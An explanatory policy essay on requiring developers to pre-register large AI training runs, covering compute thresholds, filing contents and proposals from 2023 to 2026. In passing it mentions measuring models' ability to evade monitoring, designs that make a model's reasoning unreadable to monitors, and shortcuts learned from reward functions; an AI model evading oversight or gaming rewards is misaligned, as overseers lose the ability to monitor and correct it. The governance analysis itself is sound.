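# Pre-registration of large AI training runs: how it would work and how far experts support it

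## What registering a training run in advance means

Pre-registration of large AI training runs is a proposal that developers, the companies or institutions that train AI models, file details of a planned run with a public authority before it starts. It would apply only to runs above a certain size. In the basic version, the developer would have to notify the authority but could go ahead without waiting for permission. Researchers asked a panel of experts about the idea in 2023, and the US Commerce Department drafted a similar rule in 2024.

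### What a training run is

Today's large AI models consist mostly of parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Computers pass a batch of data through it, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this with more batches for weeks or months. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind that produces a model or substantially extends an existing one. Developers usually follow the first large run with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), defined a training run more broadly, as any learning from data using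 computing power, including fine-tuning.

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s is a rate: how many operations a chip or a cluster of chips performs each second.)

As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was xAI's run for its Grok 4 model, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some developer has probably passed that figure without publishing it. A chip sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one modern AI chip can manage, would need nearly 16,000 years to complete such a run. A hundred thousand of them running nonstop would need 58 days. In practice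 the run would take longer, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips has a capital cost of three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A training programme at the 2026 frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training runs are also getting longer. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027 (with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029). Runs longer than roughly nine months stop making economic sense.

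A developer has to arrange chips, power, data and staff well before training begins, so it has plans it can report to a government in advance. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that the company already knows when, where and how the run will happen, and that writing it down costs little compared with the run itself. That seems right for dates, sites and operation counts, but it is less clear that the company knows what the finished model will be able to do, and Belfield grants that forecasts from compute and data can be wrong. Without advance notice, a government learns of a powerful new model from the company's own announcement, which Belfield says was normal until about 2024.

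None of this holds for small runs. Developers start experimental ones all the time and abandon many of them. The size limit therefore spares small companies some paperwork and also confines the duty to register to runs planned months ahead.

### The 2023 wording

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 51 experts on 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They defined these as companies that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their main examples were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they also included Microsoft and Meta. Under statement 43, an "appropriate state actor" would receive registrations from these labs for "upcoming training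 runs above a certain size". The average answer was just above "somewhat agree".

The statement gives very little detail on which to base a law. "Size" could mean compute, the number of parameters, the amount of data or the cost, and the statement gives no figure for any of them. It also doesn't name the public body that would receive the filings. Schuett and colleagues left this open on purpose, and afterwards speculated that respondents had been unsure which authority would be appropriate. The statement doesn't specify what a filing should contain, though one respondent suggested that labs give the amount of compute, the training data and the number of parameters. "Upcoming" could describe a run that starts in a year or the next morning. The statement also doesn't specify whether the authority may ask questions, inspect or object, or what happens to a lab that never files.

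The statement also concerns what labs *ought* to do, so either a voluntary scheme or a law would satisfy it. Read literally, it does not cover a university consortium, or a trading firm that trains a very large model for its own use. The survey team deliberately kept all 50 statements abstract, and they suspect this raised agreement. Experts who chose "strongly agree" may have pictured anything from a two-line email to a hundred-page dossier.

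### Five duties that resemble it

Several other duties sound similar to pre-registration and often appear in the same proposals. They give a government quite different information, so it matters which one a law requires or an expert is discussing.

**Registering a developer** puts the organisation on a list, usually once. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) mentions that securities brokers in the United States register with the government in this way. An equivalent for AI would show a government who trains large models, but not when the next run begins.

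**Registering a finished model** happens after training. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that developers enter each qualifying model in a national database before releasing it to the public, and check the entry twice a year. They considered an earlier filing date but rejected it. They argue that early information is less reliable, since developers cannot yet report test results or the compute that fine-tuning will take, and that many models go through rounds of development but are never released. The drawback of waiting is that models that developers use only internally never appear in the database.

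**Notifying before deployment** also happens after training, but it is a single message and leaves no standing record. The GovAI survey covered it separately in statement 46, under which labs would tell state actors before deploying powerful models. By then the model exists, so a thief could steal it or the company's staff could already be using it. An authority has time to act before the model exists only if it is notified before the training run.

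**Assessing risk before training** is separate from registering a run. Number 13 in the survey was that labs should assess risk before they train powerful models, and a lab could do this without any outsider learning that a run was planned. A developer could also register a run on time without having thought about its dangers.

**Licensing** means that the developer must get permission before it acts. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a scheme, in which the developer submits a "Training Authorization Application" with a full specification of the model's architecture and training data, and a board can reject the application. If the authority does nothing, the run can go ahead under pre-registration but not under licensing.

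Notification can work much like licensing in practice if the law adds a waiting period and a power to object, as merger control does in many countries. Some supporters want to move in that direction. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path that begins with advance notice of frontier runs, continues with a duty to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and might end with regulators approving particular runs. A person can favour advance notice without favouring approval, but opponents have some reason to expect one to lead to the other.

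### How the idea developed

People complained that governments cannot see what AI developers are doing before anyone proposed registering training runs. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) urged governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, starting with small pilot projects. This monitoring would cover the whole field and would not require developers to file anything for each run.

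In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a technical way to check whether developers obey rules on large-scale training. The difficulty is showing that a developer did not carry out a forbidden run, which it can do partly by accounting for the runs it did carry out. A register of declared runs would supply part of that account.

The GovAI survey ran a few weeks later, from 26 April to 8 May. Its statements came from the labs' existing and planned practices, the literature and conversations with experts, so the idea of registering runs was probably already in circulation.

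Two more detailed proposals appeared the same year. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that labs voluntarily send the British government a "training run report" at several stages, the first of them ideally at least a month before training. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a compulsory national registry in which developers would confidentially describe the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models. Their stated aim was to learn who is training the most sophisticated models, but the sanction came later in a model's life: it would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered one. (Hadfield and Whittlestone were also among the 51 people who answered the GovAI survey. The circle was small.)

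The US government then went further than the registry proposals by asking about planned training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies on "ongoing or planned" training of certain powerful models. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that amounted to pre-registration. Developers would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned to carry out within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final.

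Other proposals differ on when developers should report and what they should disclose. In the same month as the Commerce draft, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, who worked with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, proposed registration before deployment. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without better visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Yet its minimum reporting list covers only capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, not planned runs. The California, New York and Illinois laws covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. General support for government visibility into AI is therefore weak evidence of support for registering training runs.

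### The comparison with clinical trials

Scientists use the word "pre-registration" for a practice with a different purpose. Before collecting data, a researcher deposits the hypotheses and the planned analysis in an archive that records the date. Otherwise, the researcher could easily try twenty analyses, publish the one that worked and present it as the original plan. Schuett and colleagues did this for the GovAI survey. They filed a pre-registration and an analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, an online archive, and listed their departures from it in an appendix.

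Clinical trial registers record a trial before the first patient enrols, which makes it harder to conceal the trial if the drug fails. Registering a training run in advance has a similar benefit. If the developer later shelves the model or keeps it for internal use, the authority still knows that the run was planned.

The rest of the analogy is looser. A training run does not have to test a hypothesis, and a filing about it would mainly describe how much compute it would use, where and when. Trial registers are open to the public, but Hadfield and colleagues propose that governments keep filings on training runs confidential to protect trade secrets. Medical researchers also need to publish in leading journals, which since 2005 have refused trials that investigators did not register at the outset. AI companies can do without journals, so the pressure to register has to come from the law or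 from customers.

Belfield proposes that developers state before training what level of capability and risk they expect. Others could then compare the forecast with the compute and data in the same filing, and later with the testing plans that the company actually carried out. This would bring the registration of training runs closer to pre-registration in science, where researchers fix a prediction in advance, although a developer could protect itself by forecasting vaguely.

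McKernon and colleagues note that US law requires registration of new drugs before clinical trials, of pesticides before manufacture and of nuclear facilities from the design phase on, in each case before the product can harm the public. By that standard, whether to register AI models or training runs depends on when a model first becomes dangerous. If the danger begins with release, registering finished models is early enough. McKernon and colleagues accept that it can begin sooner, through loss of control in testing or through theft, and they think governments should eventually have insight into models during development. For now they recommend registering finished models, because registering training runs would take far more government infrastructure and far more cooperation from developers.

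## Which training runs would have to be registered

A developer has to know before training starts whether it must register, so the test has to use something already in the training plan. Training compute is the obvious candidate because developers estimate it beforehand anyway, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a detailed defence of this approach. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until they have trained it, or count its users until they have released it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly explains that lawmakers use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies, because they identify potentially dangerous systems early, if imperfectly. The two most common thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP, from the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP, from President Biden's executive order and the draft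 rule that followed it.

### Estimating compute from a plan

The simplest estimate starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so training them takes less compute than their full size suggests. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter needs for each token. Computing the model's output takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller terms.

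A developer can also start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that actually goes into training the model.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has 50,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and expects 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so the run takes 3.6 million seconds, or about 42 days.

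This run is well over 10²⁵ but short of 10²⁶. With 42 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, the same model would cross 10²⁶. An estimate based only on the number of chips and the length of the run, assuming the chips worked at full speed, would be 1.8 × 10²⁶. The design formula is probably the safer basis for a filing before training, since it doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation.

Heim and Koessler also prefer to estimate compute from the model's design. They note that there is no standard method, but they don't think the details matter much when the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right about most runs, but the details do matter for one planned at 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A law could avoid most of these disputes by requiring developers to register whenever their estimate is close to the threshold, since an unnecessary filing is a small burden.

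The European Commission (2025) lets developers use either formula. An annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models describes them as a "hardware-based approach" and an "architecture-based approach". The current version dates from 18 July 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, warns that the guidelines are likely to change as the technology does.

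### What counts toward the total

Now suppose the same developer follows the 42-day run with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training, mostly reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the higher threshold of 10²⁶. On the same cluster and at the same pace, post-training would take about 17 days, and the total would pass the threshold roughly a day before post-training ends.

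For the authority to get notice before the first run, the law has to refer to the total that the developer plans, including post-training. A developer that decides on the extra post-training later would have to file at that point. If the law referred to the actual total instead, the developer would not have to file until it reached 10²⁶, when the model is nearly finished. Nor would it have to file at all if each run counted separately, because neither is large enough.

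Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the compute used in the first large run, which developers call pre-training. They give three reasons. The research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, so a threshold that combined pre-training and fine-tuning compute would have no empirical basis. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of (leaving aside a small robotics model). And many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring each version would be a great burden.

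The argument about burden still holds for small adjustments by outside companies. The argument about size is now weaker, because developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. In the example, post-training takes 42% as much compute as pre-training. Heim and Koessler recognised that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggested allowing for this when setting the threshold, perhaps with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. A government could therefore count everything and set the threshold at 10²⁶, or count only pre-training and set it nearer 10²⁵. Counting only pre-training is easier for everyone, but the lower threshold covers more runs.

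The EU counts computation more broadly. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

**Synthetic data** is training material that another model has produced. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on one takes. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which hardly changes the total. But developers often generate many answers and keep only the best. If this developer kept a tenth of what the model wrote, ending up with 5 trillion tokens would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the post-training. On a plain reading of the recital, all of that compute counts, because generating the rejected answers was part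 of the method.

**Distillation**, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher), is harder to deal with. A model with 40 billion active parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds, even if it gains much of the ability of a teacher trained with thirty times as much compute. Adding the teacher's compute to the small model's total would bring the small model into scope. This works when one company trains both models, but the authority then already knows about the teacher. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the small model's developer may not know how much compute it took. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways a developer can stay below a threshold.

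**Discarded runs** make the two formulas give different totals. Say the 42-day run becomes unstable at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer goes back to a copy of the model saved at 4 × 10²⁵. The finished model reflects 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, but the chips have performed 8.2 × 10²⁵. This matters little for a duty to register in advance, because developers don't plan for such failures. It seems better to leave small experiments out of the total, because adding up hundreds of them would make it depend on how a company keeps its research records.

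Finally, **one model can be trained in several runs**. Two consecutive runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each fall below 10²⁶, but together they exceed it. To close this gap, a law can make developers count the compute that went into the model they start from. If that model is another company's, the Commission's guidelines provide a rule of thumb, which according to the law firm Slaughter and May is whether the modification takes more than a third of the original model's compute. For a model that took 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 2.4 × 10²⁵, so the post-training in the example would qualify if a different company carried it out. The guidelines also include fallback figures for companies that can't know or estimate the original compute. They use the criterion to decide who is responsible for a modified model, but a register of training runs could use it too.

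### The dispute in 2024

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024, soon after the US and the EU adopted them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a passage in which Hooker calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. One of Hooker's reasons was that a developer can make a finished model more capable, and so change its risks, without further training. The developer can let the model reason at length before answering, generate many answers and pick the best, or give the model documents to consult.

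Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some real problems but had overlooked the purpose of the thresholds. They conceded that compute indicates risk only indirectly. Compute predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss tends to go with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is tight. Loss can improve smoothly while a particular ability appears to jump, and the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore describe compute as "a very crude proxy for risk" and conclude that it should serve only as a first filter, after which regulators examine the models more closely.

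They also propose that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. Filing a notice is one of the lightest legal duties, so a developer whose harmless run crosses the threshold has only wasted some paperwork. Hooker's argument has much more force against licensing, where the same crude number would determine whether a company needs permission to train.

The principle is less reassuring about dangerous runs below the threshold, because their developers never file. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually rather than suddenly. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model catch up with models given orders of magnitude more pre-training.

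### What has happened since

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Hooker on pre-training compute. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

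In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that period through post-training and reasoning.

Individual models with similar training compute and loss can also differ in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures that Anthropic released in December, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a negligible difference given the low precision of both estimates. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on the index,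 while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite having a lower (better) loss.

A registration threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training compute could easily have missed OpenAI's o3, while a threshold of 10²⁵ would probably have covered it. Epoch AI has no estimate of o3's compute, but thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which took around 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Pre-training still matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This result might be less solid than it looks, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz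 doubts that, but thinks it possible. Even if the acceleration is real, part of it could come from more efficient training rather than more compute, and a threshold in FLOP would not capture that part.

Rising efficiency was already a worry in 2024, and the clearest recent figures on it are for the price of using AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, had estimated a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

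These are costs of running finished models, so they don't imply that a 10²⁶ FLOP model will take a thirteenth of the compute to train next year. Prices also fall because of competition, which has nothing to do with training. The relevant measure for thresholds is how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. If it fell threefold a year, for example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below both thresholds.

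Lower running costs matter indirectly, because they let people spend more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of setting a training threshold, because a model below the threshold might perform like one above it if given enough computation when used. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to use most of it well, and researchers need a lot of time to raise such limits. But the paper also reproduces a result in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

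Counting the computation used to run a model toward the threshold would not work well for a duty that applies before training, because the amount depends on what users later do with the model, and one customer may use a thousand times as much as another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10²⁶ might keep compute thresholds workable. That seems the most practical response for pre-registration, because a lower threshold covers more of the models that reasoning and reinforcement learning could later make powerful, and the only drawback is additional filings.

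### How many runs that would mean, and how to move the threshold

It is hard to say exactly how many additional filings there would be, because many developers don't disclose enough to calculate their compute. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and mentions another 22 that might belong there. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Where Epoch AI had to infer compute from benchmark scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests, which is enough to put some models on the wrong side of the threshold.

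Today's numbers are certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2027 was around 30, so roughly that many models now exceed 10²⁶ if the trend has held. The best available guide for 10²⁵ is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), whose median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10²⁶. The present number above 10²⁵ is probably between 33, the mid-2025 figure, and 165.

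These figures count models rather than runs, and developers abandon some runs or keep the results to themselves. Still, the figures suggest dozens of filings a year in the near future, not thousands. A small office could read that many notices but could not evaluate that many models in depth, which is why *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that a fixed threshold could strain governments as the number of models crossing it each year grows.

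Governments could avoid some of this by moving the threshold, but they would first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler show that the same development can be a reason for either. As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs produce dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold covers more start-ups and universities, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips are a reason only to raise it, because they let more companies afford a run of a given size without making that run more dangerous. (In the figures Heim and Koessler cite, the compute that a dollar buys doubles about every two years.) Regulators may also raise the threshold if they learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or that society has adapted to them.

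The EU and the Biden administration each set a fixed compute threshold and told officials to update it. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months, though most regulators work much more slowly. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so this threshold would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 42-day run in the example would have to be registered.

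An automatic threshold also has problems. The largest run may be secret, and the authority would reveal its size by announcing a threshold based on it. The threshold would also rise with the largest runs. If they keep growing fivefold a year, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ after a year, and a run half the size of Grok 4's would no longer need a filing, even though better methods would make that run more productive than it is now. A threshold tied to the largest run makes sense for an authority that mainly wants early notice of unprecedented models, but an authority worried about a particular dangerous ability, such as help with building biological weapons, needs a threshold that stays fixed or falls.

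### Other possible triggers

The training plan includes both the number of parameters and the amount of data, but each is only one of the two inputs to the design formula. A model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens uses exactly as much compute as the one in the example, but a threshold on parameters alone would probably miss it.

"Effective compute" adjusts a training run's raw compute for the efficiency of the developer's methods. If those methods were three times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as about 2.2 × 10²⁶. In principle, this keeps thresholds from becoming outdated as methods improve. But the authority would need to know how efficient the developer's unpublished methods are, and Heim and Koessler consider effective compute much harder to obtain than raw compute.

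A spending threshold would have an advantage, since the same budget pays for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed attempts, and legislators would not have to specify which of them count. But money is an inexact measure of a run. The run in the example takes 50 million chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour, the rate Heim and Koessler assumed for a leading chip in 2024 and called optimistic, that is $90 million. Their rule of thumb of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP would make it about $50 million, because it implies more useful work from each chip. A company that owns its chips has even more room to manipulate the reported cost. A fixed sum also buys more compute every year, so the threshold would rise in FLOP unless the government kept lowering it.

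The size of the developer is easier to establish than the cost of one run. On its own it would be a poor test, because a large company runs many small experiments and a new company can raise enough money for one very large run. It could work in combination with compute, with every developer registering runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the biggest spenders also registering those above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The most direct trigger for registration would be what the developer expects the model to be able to do. Developers can forecast loss fairly well before training, but particular abilities are harder to forecast from it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" as the company's models improve over a certain range of loss, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". If he can't predict them, a duty to register that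 depends on such forecasts would be very hard to enforce, and a developer could avoid registering by understating what it expects its model to do. Forecasts are more useful as part of a filing, as Belfield proposes, than as the test for whether to file.

Pachocki's alternative is to use the loss itself, in the form of perplexity. To measure it, a developer gives the model a text it has not trained on and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed, is the loss, which is also the log-perplexity:

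log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, and Pachocki expects the new capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

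The proposal is for "common limits" that developers commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, so it is more demanding than registration. But registration could use the same measure, with developers forecasting the loss of a planned run and registering it if the forecast was below a set value. Better methods lower the loss, as more compute does, so this threshold would account for efficiency in pre-training, which a threshold in FLOP can't.

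Comparing companies is the main practical difficulty. Companies divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a common limit than they are. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion. The authority would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

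Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but named three drawbacks of using it as a limit. As oaoage summarises them, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test, and a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. The last concern is much weaker for registration, because few companies would redesign their training to avoid registering, though more might if registration led to inspections or delays.

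Reinforcement learning leaves a large gap in what a perplexity threshold would catch. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a fixed perplexity threshold would also go out of date, though more slowly than one in FLOP.

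Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers can test the first two only on a model that already exists, so before starting a new run they could test their previous model. A law might require any developer whose latest model scored above a certain level to register its next substantial run, even one below the compute threshold. That would cover a company that improves its models mainly through reinforcement learning, but the law would still have to rely on compute to identify a newcomer with no earlier model.

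## What developers would file, when and with whom

The statement in the 2023 survey did not specify what a filing would contain. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked another group of experts about pre-registration. They suggested that a filing could describe the model's architecture, how much compute the run will use, how the developer gathers and selects its data, the aims and methods of the training, and the developer's plans for managing risks.

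Most of these items also appear in the list for "current and upcoming training runs" that Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues give in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They put risk management in a separate category of information, which developers would share with each other as well as with the government. A law would need more detail than either list. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting duties should be quite specific because it is relatively clear what governments need to ask for. What to ask for is clearer for some items than for others.

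### Dates, compute and design

The easiest fields are the developer's name, the dates and the compute. In their registry proposal, McKernon and colleagues ask for a legal entity with a registration number and an emergency contact, which are hardly secret. The authority can use the expected dates to plan when testers need to be free and when the company might need help against hackers. Developers know the start date fairly well but are less sure of the end date, because runs get interrupted. Belfield points out that companies may want to keep both dates from competitors, who could use them to guess the release date and try to release first.

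The authority can use the compute figure to tell whether the run crosses a threshold and roughly how capable the model might be. Others could also use it to work out much of the run's cost, so companies may not want to publish it. McKernon and colleagues would accept a figure within 10% of the true value, including post-training. For the 42-day run and its post-training, which together take 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could report anything from about 9.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁶. That margin is adequate for describing a run, but part of the range is below the 10²⁶ threshold, so it is too wide for deciding whether the developer must register the run.

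Developers fix the number of parameters when they design the model, so they can report it exactly. McKernon and colleagues want both the total and the number active at a time. They also want a description of the architecture, detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but not for anyone to copy it. The description would cover the general type, the number and kinds of layers, any external memory, and the types of input and output. These details are among the most commercially sensitive in the filing, and McKernon and colleagues concede that regulators would find them hard to interpret or verify. A one-paragraph description is probably enough, unless the design itself affects safety, for example by making the model's reasoning unreadable to the people who monitor it.

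### Data and training methods

McKernon and colleagues would have developers report the number of training tokens to within 5% and tick the types of data on a list, such as text, video, genetic sequences or the toxicity of chemicals. They would not ask for the data's sources or copyright status at first, because they expect AI companies to resist. In an appendix on biosecurity, Kolt and colleagues go much further and call for a list of all biology-related training data, including papers and experimental protocols.

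Before training, a developer knows the amount and main types of data, though it may still adjust the mixture. The developer can only outline the data for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of it during training. The authority can learn more about specific dangers from the types of data than from any other technical field in the filing. This information is also very sensitive, because good data is a competitive advantage and a detailed list could help copyright holders sue.

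The checklist seems the better starting point, because a tick next to "genetic sequences" would give the authority a reason to ask for the details that Kolt and colleagues want. This works only if developers have a duty to answer. The US Commerce Department's 2024 draft included such a duty, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

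Training objectives are simple in pre-training, where nearly every language model learns to predict the next token. They matter more in reinforcement learning, because the choice of tasks and of the reward function, which scores the model's attempts, affects what the model becomes good at and which shortcuts it learns. Kolt and colleagues include reward functions in their list, but McKernon and colleagues ask for nothing similar. Developers will revise their reward functions as results come in, and few would willingly disclose them now that so much progress comes from this stage. A filing could instead name the kinds of task, such as programming or laboratory planning, and the share of compute spent on them. In the example, post-training uses 29% of the total compute.

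### Risk plans, sites and security

One expert who responded to Uuk and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict outcomes from a description of the training alone. That is a good reason to also ask developers how they will find out what the model can do. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, proposes a "Pre-Systems Card" for this purpose. The developer would write the card before research begins, outlining its approach to training data, planned tests and safety evaluations, responsible-AI practices and development team. It would submit the card to regulators where the law requires this. The Partnership also recommends review by independent experts and a written "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop.

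The card doesn't cover compute or dates, so it could supplement a registration but not replace it. The Partnership on AI also leaves it out of its checklist for closed development, where the company doesn't release the model. The Partnership designed its guidance to require more of developers the more widely they release a model. Pre-registration should do the reverse, because outsiders will eventually examine a released model, but an authority may learn about an internal one only from the filing.

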